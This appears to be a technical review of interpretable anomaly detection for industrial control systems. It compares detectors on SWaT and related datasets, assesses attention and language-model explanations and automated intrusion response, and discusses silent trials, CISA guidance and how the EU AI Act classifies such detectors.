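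| Test data | GeCo | SIMPLE | Mined invariants | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 86%, 4 | 75%, 18 | 86%, 182 | 75%, 36 |
| WADI | 79%, 0 | 64%, 8 | 43%, 2 | 64%, 7 |
| HAI | 90%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 50%, 12 | 26%, 14 |
| BATADAL | 100%, 0 | 71%, 4 | 100%, 865 | 14%, 1 |

GeCo detected the most attacks on every dataset, tying for first on two. On SWaT it detected 31 of 36 attacks, one fewer than Kravchik and Shabtai's combination of CNNs.

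The comparison probably understates the LSTM's performance. Kim and colleagues reported 29 detected attacks and 20 false alarms on SWaT, but the reproduced version detected 27 attacks and raised 36 false alarms. They had also designed the LSTM for one reading a second, and BATADAL has one an hour. GeCo's safety factor also differed between datasets. It was about 1.4 on three of them and 8 on HAI, while Wolsing and colleagues advise new users to start at 1.5. A plant without recorded attacks would have no obvious way to discover that it needed a factor of 8.

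GeCo, run with default settings and the standard templates, detected all five attacks in a 41-channel Tennessee Eastman recording without a false alarm. But the recording contained less than seven hours of test data, so it gives little indication of how many false alarms a chemical plant would get in a month.

GeCo also tolerates some contamination in its training data. When Wolsing and colleagues added two attacks to the training data of each of the four main datasets, F1 fell by four percentage points on average.

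### Rules that engineers write

Wolsing and colleagues also collected 63 invariants for SWaT that other researchers had written by hand. They dropped 16 because these raised too many false alarms, and 14 as duplicates. The remaining 33 detected 19 of the 36 attacks with three false alarms. GeCo detected 12 more attacks, with one more false alarm.

The experts' rules were precise but covered too little of the plant, and some were wrong. A quarter of the original rules didn't fit normal operation well enough to use, and one of the remaining 33, as printed, requires a pump to run when the tank it draws from is low. Anyone familiar with the plant can correct such a rule in a minute, but someone first has to read all the rules, and reread them after each change to the plant.

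Mining rules from data avoids having to write them by hand but can produce far too many alarms, such as the 865 on BATADAL. If-then rules also need categories, so a person or a program must decide where a "high" tank level begins. If "medium" covers everything from 500 to 800 mm, a reading frozen at 700 mm is always medium, and a rule that uses only these categories can't detect that the reading has stopped changing.

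In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) used process mining, which reconstructs a plant's normal sequence of states from its records. Process mining needs discrete states as input, so they compared several ways of dividing continuous readings into states. The best one depended on which measure of detection they used. Dividing the readings into equally populated groups gave a precision of 0.71 but a recall of 0.00 after rounding, so most of the alarms were correct, but the detector missed almost everything it should have found.

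The team made these comparisons using labelled attacks, which plants usually don't have, so an engineer would have to choose the categories without knowing how they affect detection. GeCo's equations avoid this choice by using the continuous readings directly, but they still depend on the templates and the safety factor.

### Simple methods on a real plant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from testbeds and simulators. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) used recordings from a real 143-channel sodium test loop and a Tennessee Eastman simulation. He altered normal recordings to imitate attacks, then set each detector's threshold so that at most 0.1% of normal scores exceeded it. With one score every 30 seconds, this allows about three false alarms a day.

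On the real plant, the best of four classical detectors flagged practically all altered readings in seven of nine kinds of disturbance. The better of two neural detectors, an autoencoder and an LSTM, never flagged more than 12%. On the simulator, the neural detectors had caught 90% or more in two of seven kinds. Operators who chose a network for its simulator results could therefore find that it performs much worse on their plant.

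The gap is large, but the test favours the classical group in some ways. It compares the best of four classical detectors with the best of only two neural ones, and Blakely tuned none of them for the plant. The altered recordings also came from the detectors' training period, which could affect a flexible network differently from a simple method.

Not all the simple detectors worked well. One of the classical four, which looks for sudden changes, did worse than chance when an attacker fixed a sensor at an abnormal value, because a constant reading changes less than a normal one. PCA separated those readings from normal ones perfectly. All the detectors missed attacks that replayed old readings in place of live ones.

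Readability did not guarantee success either. A Bayesian network, whose links a person could inspect, flagged 2% or less in eight of the nine kinds of disturbance, as did another detector that models dependencies between channels. The Bayesian network received only 25 of the 143 channels because learning links between all of them takes too long.

### Do attention weights explain an alarm?

Some graph networks offer a readable by-product. To process channel *i*, the network gives every other channel *j* an attention weight *A*ᵢⱼ and mixes their information accordingly:

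*h*′ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ + β*h*ᵢ.

Here *v*ⱼ summarises the recent readings of channel *j*, and *h*ᵢ summarises those of channel *i*. Drawing the largest weights as arrows produces what looks like a diagram of cause and effect.

However, a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. If each summary were a single number, a pump with a weight of 0.6 and a summary of 0.1 would contribute 0.06, while a valve with a weight of 0.2 and a summary of 0.9 would contribute 0.18. The picture would still give the pump the thicker arrow, and it omits the term β*h*ᵢ. As with attributions, even an arrow that accurately shows influence may not point to the cause.

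*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) compared such arrows with what is known about SWaT. The network raised alarms for 20 attacks. In 15 cases, its three most anomalous channels included at least one that the attackers had targeted. The arrows fully or partly matched known causes and effects in 12 cases.

The scoring behind these figures was lenient. An arrow could count as partly correct even if it pointed in the wrong direction, and one alarm counted as a correct detection although it came 15 seconds before the labelled start of the attack. The researchers describe themselves as non-experts in water treatment, and they did not compare the results with randomly drawn arrows. In a plant as interconnected as SWaT, a fair number of random arrows would also look plausible.

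The attack on the third-stage pressure reading lasted 16 minutes, and the alarm came about 14 minutes in. The arrows then linked the pressure sensor to a flow meter in the last stage. This link is real, because a false pressure reading can trigger backwashing, which cleans the filter with water from the last stage. An operator could learn something from the arrows, but would have little time left to use it.

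Without information about the plant's layout, the network also linked pumps and valves that merely behaved alike. A simple map connecting all the equipment within each stage removed many of these false links. But Koistinen and colleagues warn that a strong map may also remove real links between distant stages, such as the one created by backwashing.

PCGAT is a recent network built on a plant's physical process and its controllers. Its developers argue that attention learned from data alone can mislead operators about the source of an anomaly. A map of the plant reduces this risk, but the weights on the remaining connections are still learned from data.

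### Language models that write a diagnosis

A language model can turn a detector's output into sentences. The quality of those sentences depends on what evidence the model receives, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* describes this in unusual detail. Its system, SCDT, works in four steps:

1. For each sensor and combination of actuator states, the software groups normal windows of 30 readings and records the usual range of 13 statistics, such as the lowest value and the slope.
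2. A language model, GPT-5-mini, describes each group in a sentence or two, for example as a steadily rising level.
3. In service, the software checks whether the current window falls within a normal range for the current actuator states.
4. A second use of the language model compares the current window with the descriptions and names the actuators whose expected behaviour fits worst.

The language model receives only the actuator states, the detector's decision, the actuators most closely related to the sensor, and a summary of how the window differs from normal. It doesn't see the raw readings of the whole plant, which limits how much it can invent. The numerical check decides clear cases, so the language model can't overrule it there. If the current combination of actuator states is new, however, the language model may have to decide whether the window is normal, and a plausible-sounding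 mistake could then suppress a real alarm.

The paper tests detection on three datasets but illustrates the diagnoses with a single case. Attackers had forced open the inlet valve of SWaT's first tank, and the language model named the valve and the outlet pump as suspects. This answer is useful, although only the valve was correct. No operators took part, and one successful example can't show how often the diagnosis would be wrong. A newer language model might write better sentences, but it would still have only the detector's evidence.

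*AXIS* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model three inputs: the readings in the suspect interval as text, a second network's summary of how those readings fit into the whole series, and general information about anomalies learned in training. The system explains only one channel at a time, and someone has to supply the start and end of the anomaly. For the frozen tank, it could explain that a level that normally rises and falls has gone flat, but it couldn't mention the open valve, which makes the flat line dangerous.

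On the team's benchmark, AXIS scored 4.19 for multiple-choice questions, barely ahead of a language model given a plot of the data (4.09). Its score fell to 3.02 for open-ended explanations, the kind an operator would need. The benchmark consists of artificial curves with reference answers written by other language models, so a high score shows that AXIS describes shapes well, but not that it can diagnose faults in a plant.

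*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports better detection than an isolation forest in four short simulated attacks, with every alarm inside the attack periods. The result was the same with two language models, so it probably comes from the model of the plant and the smoothing of its alarms. The result provides little evidence about whether the explanations are good.

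Using a language model as the detector itself removes the readable evidence. When Lenz and colleagues tried this on SWaT, analysing the whole plant required more than the 96 gigabytes of memory on their graphics hardware. When they analysed individual stages, the model raised almost constant alarms in all but one, and they couldn't work out why.

### Explanations that mislead

A convincing explanation of a wrong alarm may be worse than no explanation. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) measured this for product inspection in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their system, CONVAD, first estimates whether an image shows certain features, such as a hole or visible ink, and then usually decides from a weighted sum of those estimates. Its explanation lists the features that contributed most. The other two systems tested, Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT, use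 language models that can process images.

In the study, 32 people gave 582 responses. They looked at a product, the system's verdict and its explanation, then judged whether the verdict was right and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counted as misleading if the person found it at least partly helpful but misjudged the verdict.

| System | Helped people judge the verdict correctly | Misled them |
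|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 73.5% | 3.1% |
| Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% |

This supports the idea that an explanation built into the decision is safer than one written afterwards. But people saw mostly different images for each system, and the study did not equalize the systems' error rates. A more accurate system has fewer chances to mislead, so some of CONVAD's advantage may come from more accurate verdicts.

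The result applies only partly to a control room. The participants were graduate students and researchers who could look at the product and see the hole. An operator can't see inside the tank, and the sensor reading they would check may itself be false. CONVAD also learns its features from images of real or artificial defects, and most plants have few examples of attacks to learn from.

The share of wrong alarms also differs between image inspection and a control room. Suppose an inspection system is wrong about one image in ten, and all its misleading explanations accompany those errors. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that its explanations misled people on 31% of its errors. In a control room where 99 alarms in 100 are false, misleading explanations at that same rate per error would mislead the operator about 31 times in every 100 alarms.

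### Does accuracy have to cost readability?

There is probably a trade-off between readability and performance. GeCo's standard equations use only the previous reading of a channel and at most three others, so they can't directly represent a reaction that responds ten minutes after a valve moves, whereas a network with a long enough window can. Without real defects to learn from, CONVAD scored 0.81 at telling faulty products from good ones, while less readable systems scored between 0.86 and 0.97. Haldimann and colleagues' penalty made the faulty sensor easier to find but made faults harder to detect.

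In SCDT's own comparison, a network that combines graph and recurrent layers had a higher F1 than SCDT on HAI (0.80 against 0.73) and WADI (0.61 against 0.58), but a lower one on SWaT. The same comparison also shows how easily a weak baseline can suggest a trade-off between readability and performance. It reports an F1 of 0.23 for PCA on SWaT, whereas Sarfraz and colleagues got 0.83 with the same method. The networks' complexity seems to help a great deal if PCA scores 0.23, but hardly at all if it scores 0.83.

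For water plants like SWaT, there is little evidence that a detector must be opaque to be accurate. GeCo comes within one attack of the best CNN result, and linear copies of several deep detectors work about as well as the originals. Accuracy may still require opacity in chemical plants with slow or strongly nonlinear reactions, since GeCo's success on five simulated attacks is too small a test to rule this out.

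Even where a network detects more attacks, the operator still has to find the cause in time to prevent damage. Suppose a network detects 32 attacks and the operator traces half of them in time, while a readable detector detects 28 and the operator traces three-quarters. The operator would prevent damage in 16 cases with the network and 21 with the readable detector. Nobody has measured these shares, so the example shows only that slower diagnosis can outweigh a small advantage in detection.

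A plant could also run both detectors, and treat a network alarm as a reason to investigate rather than to act when the readings break no equation. The network might then still catch something the equations can't express. But Lenz and colleagues point out that every additional detector needs its own training data and tuning, and that it is unclear how to combine the detectors' alerts. The operator would also still get the network's false alarms, which would come without an explanation.

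## What should be settled before such a detector is used in a control room?

Before using any detector, a plant has to decide who receives its alarms, whether software may act on them, and whether the detector runs live or only helps with investigations afterwards. The evidence so far supports letting people decide how to respond to alarms, and running the detector for several months before operators see them. In the European Union, these choices affect whether the detector counts as a high-risk AI system, although the rules for such systems don't apply until December 2027.

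The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The guidance recommends that plants first check whether an established method would meet their needs. For a water works, that would mean comparing a neural network with PCA or GeCo's equations, which have done about as well on the test data.

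### Who receives the alarm?

Because the detector's score doesn't distinguish faults from attacks, an alarm sent only to the operator, only to the engineer or only to the security analyst will sometimes reach the wrong person. An operator can close a valve within seconds but already has the ordinary alarms to deal with. An engineer can study the errors and retrain the network but may only work during the day. A security analyst can look for an intruder but may not know that a contractor is cleaning the tank.

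One solution is to use two thresholds. Scores above the higher one go to the operator at once, and those between the two go on a list that an engineer reviews each morning. This would protect the operator from most false alarms. But the most urgent problems don't always score highest, so a slow overflow could wait on the engineer's list until morning.

Sorting alarms by equipment is probably better. If each stage of the plant has its own score, alarms from the few tanks or reactors where a delay would be dangerous can go to the operator, and the rest can go to the engineer. Staff can then also write a response in advance, which they can't do when one score covers the whole plant. For the intake tank, the instruction might be to compare the level with the flows, send someone to look into the tank, and close the inlet valve if nobody can get there within three minutes.

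CISA and its partners recommend written procedures of this kind, with clear responsibilities for everyone involved. They also want staff to practise checking the software's output against other instruments or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. For the frozen level reading, looking into the tank is the check that an attacker can't falsify.

### Should the software act on the plant?

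Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a program that responds to intruders without human approval. It protects a software copy of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, it receives six counts of network packets and chooses whether to do nothing, reset one computer, reset the process at one tank, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password and network address, which shuts the intruder out. A reset can also briefly interrupt the process, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*.

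The program learned by trial and error to keep a total cost low. A tank under the attacker's control costs 10 points every 30 seconds. Resetting a tank costs 3 points, resetting a computer costs 2, and resetting everything costs 12. Le and Stadler compared the program with a simpler strategy that resets a tank when the expected cost of leaving it alone exceeds the cost of the reset. If *p* is the probability that the attacker controls the tank, that means

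10 · *p* > 3,

or a probability above 30%. If a reset cost 9 points, the probability would have to be above 90%. The costs therefore largely determine how readily the software interrupts the plant, and people who know the process should set them. In a reactor that needs constant cooling, an interruption could be worse than the attack.

The best version of the program keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them every 30 seconds. Le and Stadler tested it against three kinds of attacker, in 20 runs of 50 minutes each. It performed nearly as well as a version that could observe everything the attacker did.

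The main advantage of automatic action is speed. In the example of the tank that overflows in eight minutes, a program that decides every 30 seconds could respond several minutes before an operator who has to check a list of suspects, and a flood of alarms wouldn't slow it down.

But every run in the test included an attacker, so the results are little evidence of what the program would do in a healthy plant. A program that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly ordered a reset in one decision out of 1,000, the plant would have about three unnecessary resets a day.

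The model also makes resets look less harmful than they may be. In the model, a reset returns a tank to normal within 30 seconds, whereas SWaT took nearly two hours to stabilise after the attack on its intake tank. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety and did not study other plants or types of attack. Pogorelec adds that the program updates its estimates using a description of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have.

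An intruder who knew how the program worked could also imitate the network traffic of an attack and make the program reboot the tanks repeatedly. None of the three simulated attackers tried this.

An LSTM that monitors sensor readings would be an even weaker basis for automatic action. Where real anomalies are rare, most of its actions would be mistakes, and its anomaly score doesn't show which equipment to act on. CISA and its partners advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend having a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails.

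Asking an operator to confirm each action is only a partial safeguard. An operator with 30 seconds to approve a shutdown might follow poor advice, as many people with a timer did in the puzzle experiment. For the confirmation to be a real check, the operator needs enough time and information to refuse.

Some useful options lie between a bare alarm and automatic action. Pogorelec suggests displaying the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer, which doesn't require a program that resets anything. For the few cases where a person would always be too slow, engineers can write a fixed rule in the control program, such as closing the inlet valve when the measured flows imply that the tank is nearly full. Everyone in the control room can read such a rule, and engineers can test it before it goes into service.

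### Live alarms or analysis afterwards?

A plant can also benefit from a detector without showing its alarms to operators. After an incident, an engineer can run the network over the historian's data to find out when the readings first became abnormal and which channels were involved. False alarms matter much less then, because the engineer already knows something went wrong. Explanations also improve, because the engineer has time to look for the true start of the attack, and knowing the start made LEMNA much more accurate.

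The practitioners whom Fung and colleagues interviewed already analyse data to improve their alarm rules. A network could help by finding combinations of readings that the existing rules miss. For example, if it flagged the frozen tank level in an old recording, an engineer could write a rule that compares the level with the flows. Operators would then get a readable alarm the next time it happened.

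Analysis after the event can't prevent the first overflow, but it is still a sensible first use because it adds nothing to the operators' workload and shows whether the network detects anything that the ordinary alarms don't. For slow problems, such as a valve wearing out, a weekly report to the maintenance team could be enough, without a live alarm.

### A silent trial beside the existing alarms

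A plant that wants live alarms should first run the detector where it can do no harm. CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment set aside for testing, then moving to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, and only then to the plant itself. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI access to that network.

In a silent trial, the detector receives a one-way copy of the live readings. Operators work with their existing alarms and don't see the new ones. The software timestamps and logs every input, score, alarm and list of suspect channels so that nobody can revise the results later. Engineers fix the threshold, smoothing and grace time before the trial starts, because choosing them on the test data has made many published detectors look better than they are. PCA or another simple detector can run on the same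 data for comparison.

| What to measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| False alarms per shift | An engineer checks each alarm against the shift book and maintenance records, and counts unexplained alarms separately |
| Detection delay | The time from the start of the anomaly to the alarm, and whether an ordinary alarm or an operator was quicker |
| Rank of the true cause | The faulty channel's place on the list at the moment of the alarm, once a repair has confirmed the fault |
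| Time to diagnosis | How long operators take to find the cause of replayed events, with and without the detector |
| Performance after a process change | The same measures before and after a new set point, a replaced valve or a similar change |

The engineer should check the alarms every day rather than at the end of the trial. If an alarm points to a real danger, the engineer has to tell the operators at once, even though this spoils the comparison. At three alarms a day and 20 minutes each, the checking takes about 90 hours of an engineer's time over a three-month trial.

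How long the trial should last depends on how few false alarms the plant will accept. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of *f* a month, the chance of seeing none in *T* months is

e^(−*f* · *T*).

A detector that averages one false alarm a month would still have none in 37% of months, so one quiet month is weak evidence that its true rate is lower. It would have none in only 5% of three-month periods, so three quiet months are fairly good evidence. The engineer should also record the number of false alarms in the worst shift, because a detector that averages one per shift could still produce 20 in a single night.

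The rate of missed anomalies is harder to measure because real anomalies are rare. If only three occur during the trial, a detector that catches just 37% of anomalies still has a 5% chance of catching all three. The team therefore has to create some anomalies, for example by altering copies of normal recordings, as Blakely did with the data from the sodium loop. If the detector catches 30 out of 30 of these, it probably catches more than 90% of anomalies like them.

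However, a test on an altered copy can credit the detector with catching an attack it would miss in practice. Suppose the team freezes the tank level at 700 mm in the copy. The real PLC still receives the true level and closes the valve when the tank is full, so the copy shows the valve closing at 700 mm. The detector might raise an alarm because of this mismatch, which wouldn't occur in an attack that also deceived the PLC. A simulator or a spare rig avoids this problem because the false reading reaches the controller too.

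A silent trial can't measure time to diagnosis, since nobody in the control room sees the alarms. To measure it, the plant has to replay events to its own operators on a training simulator, some with the detector's help and some with only the ordinary screens. The sessions should include the usual background alarms and plenty of false ones from the detector, or the operators will learn to trust it more than they should. The team should count wrong diagnoses as well as slow ones. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects, partly because practitioners distrust vendors' technology, and these sessions would also serve that purpose.

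The trial should include at least one planned change to the process, to show how the detector handles drift. If false alarms rise from one a week to ten a day after a valve replacement, and retraining needs two weeks of new data, the plant effectively has no detector for those two weeks. Managers should know about such gaps before they depend on the detector.

The plant also needs to decide in advance what counts as success. CISA and its partners give a fictional example of a project to predict generator failures, with precise targets such as 25% less downtime, but the target for false alarms is only that they be rare and come with context. A plant could set its own limits, such as at most one false alarm a month for the operator and the true cause among the top five channels in four cases out of five. CISA and its partners also recommend similar limits for a detector in service, so that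 the plant returns to its non-AI systems when performance falls too low.

### When would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's text, reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. The recital gives systems that monitor water pressure as a possible example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

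In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's general definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the vendor, determines the intended purpose. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency doesn't have a safety function.

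The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to make this more concrete. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the category covers only companies that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. Under the draft, safety functions include monitoring for situations that may directly lead to physical harm, which describes a live overflow alarm quite well.

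The European Commission's own examples are less clear. *Critical Infrastructure* classifies software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. But it doesn't classify software as high-risk if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check or warns the grid's control centre of an impending outage. A detector that warns an operator about an overload seems to fit both the high-risk and the non-high-risk descriptions. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that human involvement doesn't rule out a high-risk classification, so keeping the detector advisory is not a reliable way to avoid one.

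The cybersecurity exclusion also fits these detectors poorly. The European Commission's example is software that monitors network traffic, alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. A neural network that monitors tank levels and flows raises the same alarm for a broken sensor as for a falsified one, and operators would rely on it for both. Even if the vendor sells it purely as protection against attacks, a regulator could doubt that this is its only purpose. Le and Stadler's program reads only network traffic, but it also resets the process, so it isn't a clear case either.

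| Use of the detector | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Live overflow warnings at a water company designated as critical | Probably |
| Monitoring of network traffic for the security team only | Probably not |
| Live monitoring of process readings, sold only for detecting attacks | Unclear |
| Analysis of recordings after an incident | Probably not |
| Live alarms in a chemical plant | Not as critical infrastructure, but possibly under product safety law |

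Chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure. A detector in one could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

These answers could change because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

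### What the Act would require

Two articles bear directly on the opacity of a high-risk detector. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The standard is an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so the article probably doesn't require a network whose weights people can read. A vendor could argue that known error rates, expected values and a tested list of suspect channels are enough, but would find it harder to defend a bare score that nobody in the control room can interpret.

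Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A silent trial would help them understand the detector's capacities and limitations, because it would show how often the detector is wrong in that particular plant.

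Making operators aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can warn operators not to trust the detector too much, but the plant decides how many other alarms they handle and how much time they have to check each one.

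The European Union postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by safety law. The reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Many detectors may remain exempt from the duties after the deadline. A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Retraining the same network on newer data would probably not count as a new design, but replacing an LSTM with a different kind of network might. According to McCann FitzGerald, existing systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, which could affect publicly run water works.

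A plant that wants transparency before then has to ask for it in the contract. The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners lists useful terms: the vendor should disclose where its products contain AI, report any sign that the AI can give bad advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. It also suggests asking whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. It encourages plants to explore explanation tools, but calls it an open question whether these are adequate for operational technology. The plant should therefore test the vendor's explanations in the trial along with the alarms.
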